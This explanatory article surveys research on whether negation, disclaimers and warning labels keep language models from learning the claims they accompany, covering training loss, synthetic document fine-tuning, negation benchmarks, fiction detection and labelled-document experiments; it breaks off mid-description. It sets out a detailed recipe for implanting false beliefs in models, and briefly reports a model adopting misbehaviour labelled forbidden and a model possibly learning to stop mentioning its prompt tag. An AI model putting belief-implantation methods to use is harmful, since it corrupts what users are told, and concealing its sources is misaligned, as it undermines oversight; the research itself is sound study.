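# Whether negation, disclaimers and warning labels stop language models from learning the facts they accompany

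## How a model learns from a sentence and its label

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and most of what it can say about the world comes from the documents its developers train it on. Some of those documents are false, fictional or dangerous. Developers sometimes keep such a document and attach a label to it. A label is any text or token that marks a passage as false, fictional or dangerous, such as a disclaimer in the first line or a special tag. The body is the part of the document that states the claim or procedure. Researchers have begun to test whether the label changes what a model learns from the body.

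Suppose a developer writes a short article containing a harmless, made-up claim that the town hall clock in Ostermere runs eleven minutes fast. The developer puts "The following is false" at the top and trains a model on the article along with a few thousand others like it. A user later asks the model whether the clock keeps good time, without including the article in the prompt. A person who had read the article would probably answer that they know of nothing wrong with the clock. The model may answer that way too, or it may say that the clock is eleven minutes fast. Its answer depends on what it learned from the header and the claim below it.

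### What the training objective counts

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these step-by-step probabilities; Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use the same product to score a model's possible answers to a question. Training works with the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. That sum is the loss:

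L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After each batch of text, the training algorithm changes the weights a little to lower the loss, which makes the tokens that occurred in the text more probable. Suppose the model at first gives "eleven" a probability of 1% at its place in the Ostermere sentence. That token then adds 4.6 to the loss (using natural logarithms). Once its probability reaches 50%, the token adds 0.7.

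The header's words are prediction targets like all the others, and no term in the loss makes "false" an instruction about the tokens that follow. If every article in the set opens with the same header, the model soon predicts it almost perfectly, and the header's tokens then contribute little to the loss.

The header also serves as context. Every token of the body comes after it, so strictly speaking, training raises the probability of "eleven" *given* a header that labels the article false. The user's question arrives without the header, and the model's answer therefore depends on how far the change carries over to that context. The loss doesn't determine this, because a model that produces the claim only under such headers could fit the training articles as well as one that produces it everywhere.

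Developers can separate the two roles by masking, which leaves a token in the context but drops its term from the sum. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives an example. The researchers wanted a single model to treat any statement inside a "facts" tag in its prompt as true. Their tag is the opposite of a warning, but the mechanics are the same. In one training document, they mask tokens 0 to 44, which contain the tag and a false report that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has vanished. Only tokens 45 to 231, which begin an article that treats the report as true, count towards the loss.

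Whether the false fact stayed tied to its tag depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment. At the lowest of three rates, the model went along with the false fact only when the tag was in the prompt, but at the two higher rates it also did so without the tag. With the tag present, all three versions looked alike after 64 training steps. This was a side result of choosing a learning rate, but it is a fairly direct sign that a model can apply a claim it learned with a prefix even when the prefix is absent, for reasons unrelated to the prefix's meaning.

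### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the prompt

The Ostermere article can appear in a model's pretraining data, its fine-tuning data or its prompt. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses an enormous general corpus, where the article would be one page among billions. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of text, often with exactly the same loss. Reading the article in the prompt, called in-context reading, involves no training, so the weights don't change.

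Labels should be easier for a model to apply in context, since the header and the sentence are both there when it composes its answer. But success in context is a poor predictor of success in the other two cases. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, with the name before the description, and then asked for the name given the description. The model scored close to the maximum with the whole dataset in the prompt, but near zero after fine-tuning on the same sentences. The gap narrowed on a richer dataset whose facts supported one another, and fine-tuning caught up when the researchers had a model write out the reversals and other inferences and added those to the training text. Without those additions, the fine-tuned model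 failed at some fairly simple reasoning that the same model does easily with the text in its prompt. Applying a disclaimer to the sentence below it also takes reasoning, and tests of disclaimers have shown a similar gap.

Many fine-tuning experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze each weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. The inner dimension that B and A share, called the rank, limits how complex the change to W can be. A typical rank is 64, while W has thousands of rows and columns.

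### Synthetic document fine-tuning

To study labels, researchers first need a reliable way to make a model take up a false claim when there is no label. The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), fine-tuning on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the procedure, which for the Ostermere clock would go like this:

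1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds. Perhaps a ferry company asked for the fast clock a century ago so that nobody would miss the boat.
2. Draw a handful of key facts from it.
3. For each key fact, have a language model list types of document that might mention it, such as council minutes or a travel guide.
4. Expand each type into ideas for particular documents, and write several full documents for each idea.
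5. Have a model criticise and revise every document.
6. Fine-tune the target model on the result as if it were more pretraining text.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a run with 75 document types per key fact, 40 ideas per type and one to ten documents per idea, or 3,000 to 30,000 documents per key fact. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and added a short masked prefix to the start of each synthetic document, because without these steps the model kept bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

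Slocum and colleagues got large gains from making the documents consistent with the universe context and having them state the claim plainly. Realism mattered much less, and replacing invented experts and institutions with famous real ones made no difference. A model trained on paraphrases of a single text did about as well on direct questions as one trained on many kinds of document, but it was much worse at using the claim in further reasoning. Wang and colleagues at first credited their revision step with a big improvement, but they later found that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, advise starting with about five documents, reading them, and correcting the universe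 description before generating more.

How well a model learns a claim also depends on the claim itself. Slocum and colleagues sort their false claims into four groups by how strongly they conflict with what the model has already learned. "Egregious" claims contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. "Subtle" claims are technical falsehoods that sound plausible to a non-expert, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. The other two groups are false accounts of events before and after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its pretraining text ends. Egregious claims are the hardest to implant, and the model drops them soonest. The claim about the Ostermere clock would be among the easiest to implant, because no earlier text contradicts it.

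In ordinary SDF, the documents never express doubt. Sutradhar and Roger run a final editing pass to remove hedging and any allusion to the truth. An experiment on labels uses documents of this kind but adds a denial.

### Four things "learning a fact" can mean

Someone who asks whether the model learned the Ostermere claim could have any of these in mind:

- The model stored the association. Its weights link the clock to eleven minutes fast, whether or not the link ever shows in an answer.
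- The model asserts the claim as true, and tells the user that the clock runs eleven minutes fast.
- The model recalls the claim with its label: there is a story about the clock running fast, and the story is false.
- The model is willing to state the content on request, whatever it would say about its truth.

Storage is the hardest of these to rule out. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on the same invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." One copy had earlier been trained on other facts in five phrasings, the other only on plain statements. Both could complete the plain statement for nearly every new capital. When the request was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the first copy answered correctly 97.7% of the time and the second 0.0%, even after four times as much training on the new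 facts. The second copy had still stored the facts, because its accuracy rose to 96.3% when the researchers took the internal state that the plain statement produces just before the answer and substituted it into the failing request. So a model's failure to answer a question about Ostermere would be weak evidence that a label had stopped it from storing the claim.

Gekhman and colleagues found a related gap in three larger open models. They trained a classifier on the models' internal states to pick out correct answers. It ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score based on the models' output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The models were not refusing to answer. When a model refuses, safety training stops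 it from giving content that is in its weights and that it could otherwise easily produce.

Which outcome matters depends on the text. A false claim does damage when the model asserts it, so a model that recalls the claim with its label has done what the developer hoped. But labeling a hazardous procedure "dangerous" does not contradict the procedure, and a model that repeats it with the warning has still revealed how to carry it out.

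Scoring has to distinguish responses that assert a false fact from those that repeat it and name its source. Sutradhar and Roger have a judge model check whether a response follows the false fact and, separately, whether it names the prompt as the source. In one comparison, an off-the-shelf Qwen3-8B with a false fact in its tag followed the fact in 30% of responses, but did so without naming the source in only 8%. A test of the Ostermere articles that only searched replies for the word "eleven" would count both kinds of response as the same.

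### How researchers measure belief

Belief here is shorthand for a model's tendency to answer, reason and act as if a claim were true. Wang and colleagues use the word this way and leave open whether models have beliefs in any deeper sense. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the shorthand is useful. They found that, for highly capable models, a single degree of belief inferred from some of a model's outputs predicted its responses to new prompts.

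The simplest way to test whether a model has learned a claim is to question it. Wang and colleagues use multiple-choice questions, open questions graded by another model, and a harder test that presents the true and false accounts side by side and asks which is more likely. These formats can give different results. After SDF on the false inverse cube law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem, but then picked the correct law when shown descriptions of both. Scores also need to be compared with those of the model before this training. Wang and colleagues had chosen surprising real events for their questions about events after the model's training cutoff, so the false versions often seemed more plausible to a model trained on neither.

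Downstream tasks check whether the model uses the claim when nobody has asked about it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, Slocum and colleagues asked models for code to run a smart oven. They also asked for estimates that depend on the claim indirectly, such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. In the Ostermere example, a tester might ask how long a visitor who trusts the town hall clock will wait for the noon ferry. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models trained with SDF generally passed these tests, except on some egregious claims. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar result for models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The shift in the models' answers shrank as the questions moved further from the training topics, but the training still influenced behaviour on a downstream test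 of gender bias.

Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The models kept most claims implanted by SDF, but often abandoned claims supplied only in a prompt, which had done well on the downstream tasks. How firmly a model holds a claim seems partly separate from how probable it rates the claim. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) estimates how well support for a claim survives when the model considers it alongside its other commitments. Among claims matched on probability, the less stable ones shifted more under challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject tested.

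The last kind of measure examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a statement, instead of its answers. A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to sort statements into true and false. Researchers train it on statements whose truth they know, then apply it to the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues found that most claims implanted by SDF registered as true, but so did most claims supplied in a prompt, which had not held up in debate. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in one model and looked for any consistent internal difference between them. They found one for most of the false claims, though not for the most plausible. That difference may not reflect disbelief, because their synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected that instead.

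Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes on models playing historical figures such as Darwin. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B answered 98% of questions about its identity in character. But its internal representation of the period's false beliefs moved by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one, and it defended those beliefs only 14% of the time. A model can evidently learn to say something without showing other signs of believing it. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that prompting left the representations largely unchanged, which seems to conflict with the probe results of Slocum and colleagues. The difference may be due to the prompts, since Sturgeon and colleagues asked the model to play a character, while Slocum and colleagues wrote 20 prompts designed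 to convince the model and kept the best.

Sutradhar and Roger read activations with a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into words. They measure how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" surface while the model produces an answer. A false fact in the tag brings up many such words in the original model but few in their trained model, about as many as a true fact does. The same check would suit a model trained on the Ostermere articles, because a learned connection between the header and the claim should leave some similar trace. The researchers are more cautious about their behavioural scores. In a further round of training, they rewarded the model for following the false fact without mentioning the tag, and they warn that this may have taught it only to stop mentioning the tag, without changing how far it believed the fact.

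## How trained models handle negation and fiction

A disclaimer in ordinary words works only if the model connects it with the text it covers. Since 2019, researchers have tested a limited form of this ability, mostly with the word "not", on models not trained on labelled documents. The models do worse than most chatbot users would guess. However, they are very good at telling famous fiction from fact, even though novels rarely contain reminders that they are made up.

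### Filling in the blank after "not"

The early tests used BERT, a Google model from 2018 that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it. BERT could complete many factual sentences correctly, and some researchers took this as a sign that it stored facts. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted a negation into about 43,000 such sentences. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. Its first choice for "A beagle is not a type of ___" was "dog".

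A negated sentence and its original should almost never have the same answer. On the largest group of facts, about 20,000 statements from Wikidata, the larger version of BERT gave the same first choice for both in 45% of cases. ELMo, an older model, did so in 89%. There was almost no overlap for dates of birth, but the models' answers to those were often nonsense, because people rarely write that somebody was *not* born in a given year.

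The test is somewhat harsh because BERT had to fill in the blank and, as Kassner and Schütze point out, had no way to answer "don't know". Its probabilities were generally a bit lower after a negation, but not consistently enough to tell true completions from false ones.

In a second experiment, they put a wrong word and a question mark in front of sentences that BERT had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT answered "talk". When the wrong word came from BERT's runner-up answers, accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points on five of the eight question sets. Much of the drop remained after they inserted 20 neutral sentences between the word and the question. This is a problem for disclaimers, because many repeat the claim they deny. For example, "It is not true that the clock runs eleven minutes fast" also puts "eleven" into the context.

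Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT had seen too few negated sentences, so they trained a fresh copy on a toy language with equal numbers of sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad", covering 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives. For 30% of the subjects, they held back either the affirmative or the negated sentences, which BERT could in principle have worked out from the other half. It reproduced 90% of the sentences it had seen, negated or not, but only 20% of those held back. When they then trained it to classify sentences as true or false, its accuracy on new sentences rose to 100%. BERT could therefore learn how "not" changes a sentence's meaning, but predicting missing words hadn't taught it to. The toy language is very different from web text, but the experiment is an early case of a model storing negated sentences accurately without learning how they bear on the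 affirmative ones.

### Negation benchmarks from 2023 to 2026

As language models grew larger than BERT, they at first got worse at handling negation. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested a family of models of increasing size on sentences such as "An expectorant isn't a type of ___". The smallest model filled the blank with a wrong word least often. Errors were fairly rare at every size (a weighted rate below 15%), but they became much more common when the affirmative sentence came first: "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of ___". On most tests of inference with negation, the models did worse than random guessing. Only the newest instruction-tuned models, which had extra training in following requests, beat chance.

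*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews some of the work that followed. García-Ferrero and colleagues built *This is not a Dataset* (2023), a benchmark of about 400,000 sentences, and found that models relied on superficial cues. Fine-tuning helped but didn't fully fix this. Elkins and Chun (2026) tested ethical decisions and found that open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and every time under compound negation. The review's own experiments also showed that accuracy can change dramatically when the same negation is written as a prefix instead of the word "not".

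*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark, tested models, including commercial ones from 2026, on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 52% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time, and the rate across eight models ranged from 37% to 71%. When the models did change their answer, they nearly always gave something of the right kind, such as another city, so they weren't answering at random. In the open models, repetition became more common as confidence in the original answer rose.

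Hardly anyone asks what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the usual question instead. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but that doesn't rule out this possibility. The percentages probably overstate how often these models would misread a plain "this is false" in a prompt.

### What "not" does inside a model

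Language models process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons then transforms the information at each position. At the last position, the model turns the result into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested six models of roughly 7 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned, on 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the correct answer to "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" is "dog", and when "indeed" replaces "not", the correct answer is "frog". A model passed a prompt if it gave the correct answer a higher logit than the other answer in the pair. The models passed 92–97% of the affirmative prompts and 45–58% of the negated ones. Their mistakes included "An animal that cannot fly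 is a bird."

The researchers then checked whether "not" had any effect at all. Write Δ(P) for the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog" after a prompt P. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which

Δ(negated prompt) > Δ(affirmative prompt)

If "frog" leads "dog" by six points after the affirmative prompt and by one point after the negated prompt, the pair counts towards sensitivity, even though the model still answers "frog". Sensitivity was between 95% and 98% in all six models. Adding "not" nearly always shifted the logits in the right direction, but about half the time the shift was too small to change the answer.

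The later layers are partly responsible for errors on negated prompts. Zhou and colleagues restricted the attention heads from a chosen layer onward, so that a token could draw only on itself and on the first token of the prompt, which carries no useful information. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 51% to 68% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45% to 66% in Mistral-7B, and the other four models improved too. The late heads had apparently been passing on an association between "amphibian" and "frog", which Zhou and colleagues call a shortcut. They also tested versions of the model OLMo 2 saved at different points in its pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on and then partly recovered, which suggests that the model learns the association before it learns to override it. The gains from restricting attention are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best cut-off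 layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy. The resulting scores of 64–69% are also still poor for a test with only two possible answers.

Zhou and colleagues also wanted to know how a model gets a negated prompt right when it does. They compared two hypotheses. Under suppression, the model brings up animals in general and then pushes down the amphibians. Under construction, it first combines "not" and "amphibian" into a representation of the whole phrase, perhaps something close to "mammal", and this representation then brings up the answer. They found both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with construction playing the larger part. In Llama, the process goes roughly like this:

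1. Early layers copy information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By layer 4, a simple classifier can tell from that position whether the phrase is negated, with almost no errors.
2. Around layer 14 of 32, attention heads carry the combined result to the last position. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers disabled these heads.
3. The output of these heads favours words for the opposite concept. "Not gas" brings up "solid", and "not located near the ocean" brings up "inland".
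4. Later blocks of neurons turn the opposite concept into particular answers, such as "metal" for something that is not a gas.

The words the heads promoted most included words related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of examples, and the words they suppressed most included words for the original concept in more than 30%. These shares are rough because another language model classified the words as related or unrelated.

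Yoon and colleagues describe a mechanism closer to suppression in Gemma 3 12B and three other models. In their account, "not" weakens the attention heads that retrieve "Madrid", strengthens the heads that specify the kind of answer wanted, and activates neurons that favour a stock alternative such as "Paris". The model repeats the negated answer when "not" weakens the retrieval heads too little, or when the stock alternative is itself the answer to avoid.

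The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because their prompts differ. "Not a gas" has a natural opposite, while "not the capital of Spain" doesn't. The claim about the Ostermere clock is like the second, since there is no ready-made concept for a clock that is not eleven minutes fast. A denial would therefore probably have to work by weakening "eleven", and Yoon and colleagues found that weakening is often not enough when the model strongly favours the original answer. A header is harder still, because it has to cover several paragraphs, and both studies test only negations within a sentence, close to what they negate.

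### Famous fiction

A Harry Potter novel describes Hogwarts in the same declarative sentences that a guidebook might use for Eton College. If models learned everything their training text asserts as fact, they should have trouble distinguishing the fictional school from the real one.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, devised a simple test of this. They ask a model, for instance, "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is", and compare the probabilities of the next word being "real" or "fictional":

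p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

Sutradhar and Roger ran the test on Qwen3-8B with two sets of 24 pairs, each matching a fictional thing with a real thing of the same type. The first set uses famous fictional things, such as the Death Star, which is paired with the International Space Station. The second uses things the researchers made up, such as the mineral "orrenite", which is paired with olivine. They averaged p over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. Reality separation is the average p for the real things minus the average p for the fictional ones, and a perfect score is 1. They ran the same test on 25 copies of the model, each trained with SDF on a single false fact.

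| Fictional things | Model | Average p, real things | Average p, fictional things | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous | After SDF | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented | After SDF | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The original model is almost perfect on famous fiction. After SDF, separation on the invented things fell from 0.938 to 0.620, although none of them had anything to do with the training documents. The models hadn't begun to doubt real things. They had become much readier to accept a name like "orrenite" as real, apparently because they had just trained on thousands of confident documents about something false. (The researchers' own method, which ties each false fact to a tag in the prompt, did less damage, with a separation of 0.842.)

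Nutter and colleagues found more confusion between fiction and reality in the larger Qwen3-14B. Before SDF, the model gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance. After SDF meant to teach it an odd behaviour, such as promoting itself, the figures were 55% and 53%. Documents of this kind often include invented companies and people as background, which may be why the model mistook famous fiction for fact more than Sutradhar and Roger's models did. A model's judgements about what is fictional seem fairly easy to change by training it on unrelated text.

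The near-perfect score on famous fiction also needs careful interpretation. The original Qwen3-8B gave the invented things an average p of only 0.008, though none of its training documents had described orrenite as fictional. With only two answers available, it evidently classifies an unknown name as fictional by default, so a correct answer about a planet in an obscure novel wouldn't show that it had learned a label. But the name Hogwarts must have appeared very often in training, so the model has learned from something in its training text that the school doesn't exist.

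The models separate real things from made-up ones less clearly in their activations than in their answers. Nutter and colleagues trained truth probes on unrelated facts and applied them to statements that a given thing exists. For the unmodified Qwen3-14B, the probes gave these statements an average probability of 76% for real things and 45% for made-up ones, a gap of about 31 points. When the model was asked whether the things were real or fictional, the gap between the same two groups was 87 points.

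Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither, then asked again with 100 other statements in the prompt. When those statements were about nonsense places ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"), the median model stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had previously accepted. When they were about well-known fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, it stopped accepting 27% of them. The pattern was similar for word definitions and weaker for medical statements.

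Models seem to keep familiar fiction somewhat separate from their knowledge of the real world, so a reminder of it disrupts their other answers less than nonsense names do. Another possible explanation is that a page of nonsense names may just be more confusing to read. The researchers matched the letter patterns of some nonsense names to those of the fictional ones, which makes odd spelling a less likely cause but doesn't rule out every other difference between the two lists.

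### Retracted papers and an invented disease

A retraction notice, which tells readers not to rely on a paper's findings, is about as close as ordinary text comes to a disclaimer on a factual claim. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, collected 161 high-profile papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the tested models' training data ended. He gave each title and abstract to three models without web access and asked whether the paper had been retracted. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B wrongly said no for 82% of the papers, Google's Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 for 88%.

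The models had still learned about some of the retractions. They recognised 12–18% of them, and wrongly called a sound paper retracted in only about 0.1% of their usable answers. All three recognised the same 14 retractions, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. But their explanations were usually wrong. For a paper on superconductivity, Gemma cited data fabrication, but the concerns in the journal's notice were about the origin of the materials, the measurements and the processing of the data. Gemma seems to have learned that the paper was retracted and made up the reason.

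The model may have learned of some retractions but failed to recall them when asked this particular question, as happened with the model that had learned the invented capitals but couldn't complete them in a list. Many of the wrong answers cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the title and abstract, as if the model had checked only the prompt.

In the same study, Thelwall had assembled about 34,000 other papers for comparison, and three of them turned out to be retracted, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full text, the three models identified the retraction in eight of nine cases. Nine cases are very few, but the models used labels in the prompt much more reliably than labels in their training data.

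One experiment appears at first to show chatbots ignoring a disclaimer. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg describes how she invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania and wrote it up in preprints, which are papers posted online before review. She stated in the text that the entire paper was made up, thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and credited the Sideshow Bob Foundation with funding. Chatbots later suggested bixonimania to users who described pink eyelids and long hours at a screen, after first ruling out more common conditions.

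Osmanovic Thunström had mentioned bixonimania in blogs as well as in the preprints, and a peer-reviewed paper later cited it as an emerging condition. Chatbots that search the web could have found any of these pages when a user asked, without having learned anything about bixonimania in training. The episode shows how easily a false claim can reach users. It can't show what a model learns from the sentence "this entire paper is made up", because the chatbots could have picked up the name from text that didn't include that sentence.

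### Copies and corrections

Nobody controls which copies of a claim on the web carry a label. A paper may circulate for years before its journal retracts it, and Thelwall notes that archived early versions and Wikipedia pages that rely on the paper can remain after the retraction. The retraction notice is often on a separate page. If a model treats the finding as sound, its training data may have included the claim and the label together only a few times, or never.

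A model's excellent score on the test for famous fiction could come entirely from pages such as reviews, film listings and encyclopaedia entries, rather than from the word "novel" on a cover. These pages state outright that Hogwarts is a fictional school. That is an affirmative statement, and a model can learn it in the same way as it learns that Eton is in England.

A model's answer to a question about a debunked myth doesn't show what the model learned from pages that state the myth and call it false. Many web pages repeat the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains, many others quote it in order to deny it, and still others describe how the whole brain is active without mentioning the myth. A model may have learned the correct answer from those descriptions, or the wrong one from the pages that repeat the belief.

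Tests of reading don't have this difficulty, because the researcher writes everything in the prompt. They can show that a model responds to "not" or "RETRACTED" and how often this changes its answer, but not what happens to the weights when the same words appear in training data, where the loss includes the claim's tokens even if the model has processed the denial correctly. To find out what a label does during training, researchers need a claim that appears nowhere else, like the one about the Ostermere clock, documents they have labelled themselves, and a second model trained on the same documents without the labels.

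## Fine-tuning on false documents that carry disclaimers

In 2025, Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether synthetic document fine-tuning would keep working on future models, which may get better at detecting false training documents. To imitate such a model, they began every synthetic document with a disclaimer saying it was false. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and checked whether it believed the documents' claim any less than a copy trained without the disclaimer.

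The experiments otherwise used the usual 40,000 documents per claim and the same range of claims, from plausible news to egregious falsehoods such as New Zealand having a third main island.

### Disclaimers and instructions to pretend

The simplest disclaimer was one sentence stating that the document is synthetic and is meant to make language models "believe something false". A longer version also summarized the false account and pointed out which parts were wrong. The researchers also tried "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan" to see whether a more noticeable label would work better.

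Next they replaced the documents with made-up conversations between a user and an assistant, and put a disclaimer at the start of either the user's question or the assistant's answer. Finally, they gave the model the false account, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. They put this either at the top of each document or in each conversation's system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message).

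| Label | Training text | Belief in egregious claims | Belief in more plausible claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sentence disclaimer | Documents | Weaker | Little or no change |
| Disclaimer listing what is false | Documents | Weaker | Little or no change |
| "Makebelievistan" disclaimer | Documents | Weaker | Little or no change |
| Disclaimer in the user's question | Conversations | Weaker | No change |
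| Disclaimer in the assistant's answer | Conversations | Weaker, by slightly less | No change |
| Instruction to pretend | Documents | None | Weaker, but still present |
| Instruction to pretend | Conversations | None | None |

No disclaimer made much difference outside the egregious claims, however specific or conspicuous it was. Even when each of the 40,000 documents began with a list of its errors, the model came to believe the plausible claims about as strongly as it did without the list. The Ostermere claim would count as plausible, so a header would probably have done little to stop a model from believing it.

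When the researchers showed Llama the labelled documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimers and recognised the documents as false. The original model also rated most of the unlabelled documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as the labelled ones, but training on them still changed its beliefs. After training on a false claim, the model rated documents about that claim as more realistic than it had before. For some plausible claims, it even rated them as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

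Slocum and colleagues asked models trained on false documents without disclaimers to identify the false information in their recent training. The models sometimes named the implanted claim, but they did so about as often when the researchers described the information as true. The topic was evidently prominent in the models, whether or not they took the claim to be true. Running this test on a model trained with disclaimers would require the same control, in which the information is described as true.

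The researchers also tried training the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique itself, synthetic document fine-tuning, before training it on the false documents. The model's belief in the claims was just as strong as without this step.

These experiments used so much training text that they could miss a partial effect of the disclaimers. Belief in the more plausible claims was already high after 10,000 unlabelled documents, and the disclaimer experiments were based on a recipe with 40,000. If a disclaimer made each document only a quarter as effective, the model would still have had the equivalent of 10,000 unlabelled documents, and most tests would show no change.

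The egregious claims are more sensitive to any weakening of the training. Slocum and colleagues cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same. Belief in the plausible claims didn't fall, but belief in one egregious claim, about a programming habit that doesn't exist, fell from 80% to 50% on open questions. So the disclaimers may have weakened the training for every claim, but only enough to reduce belief in the egregious ones. Repeating the experiment with 2,000 labelled documents would help to settle this.

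The instruction to pretend worked much better. In conversations, it prevented belief in every group of claims. When the researchers removed the instruction at test time, the model answered truthfully, as if it had never seen the false account. The conversational format can't fully explain this, because conversations without a label implant false claims about as well as documents do, as long as the loss covers both the user's and the assistant's words.

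Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned to play a role without changing its ordinary answers. Another possibility is that the model produced the assistant's false answers by copying from the system prompt, which already contained the false account, so training may have done little to store the claim in the weights. But the same instruction was less effective above a document, even though it came with a summary of the false account there too, which counts somewhat against the copying explanation.

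An instruction to pretend also does more than a disclaimer, because it tells the model what to do with the false claim. When the researchers put a similar instruction in an untrained model's prompt, the model went along with the claim on simple questions but mostly gave it up when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. Models trained on unlabelled documents kept to the claim even when told to do this. Pretending and believing look different in these tests, and training on conversations about pretending apparently didn't turn pretending into believing.

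### Negation neglect

A model can come to treat a claim as true after training on documents that call it false, an effect Mayne and colleagues (2026) named *negation neglect*. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports that Mayne and colleagues found the effect even when strongly worded disclaimers came before and after the text. It also reports that a model fine-tuned on examples of misbehaviour marked as forbidden took up the behaviour at nearly the same rate as one trained on unmarked examples.

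Penman set out to test a method that changes the training signal instead of the text. As baselines, Penman fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in the ordinary way on false documents with and without labels. These baselines provide a second comparison, on a much smaller model than Llama 3.3 70B.

Two of the four test sets come from Mayne and colleagues and contain about 10,000 documents each. One is about the false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the other is about an invented dentist in Portland. Penman mixed each set with an equal amount of ordinary text and trained on the mixture for 656 steps. The third set covers 24 invented novelists, and the fourth covers 50 other invented subjects, each from a different field. For each of these 74 subjects, Penman trained a separate model for 20 steps on one paragraph and five paraphrases of it.

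The disclaimers are long and emphatic. One begins, "The material that follows contains claims that did not occur in any form", and continues in the same way for three more sentences. A second disclaimer follows the text.

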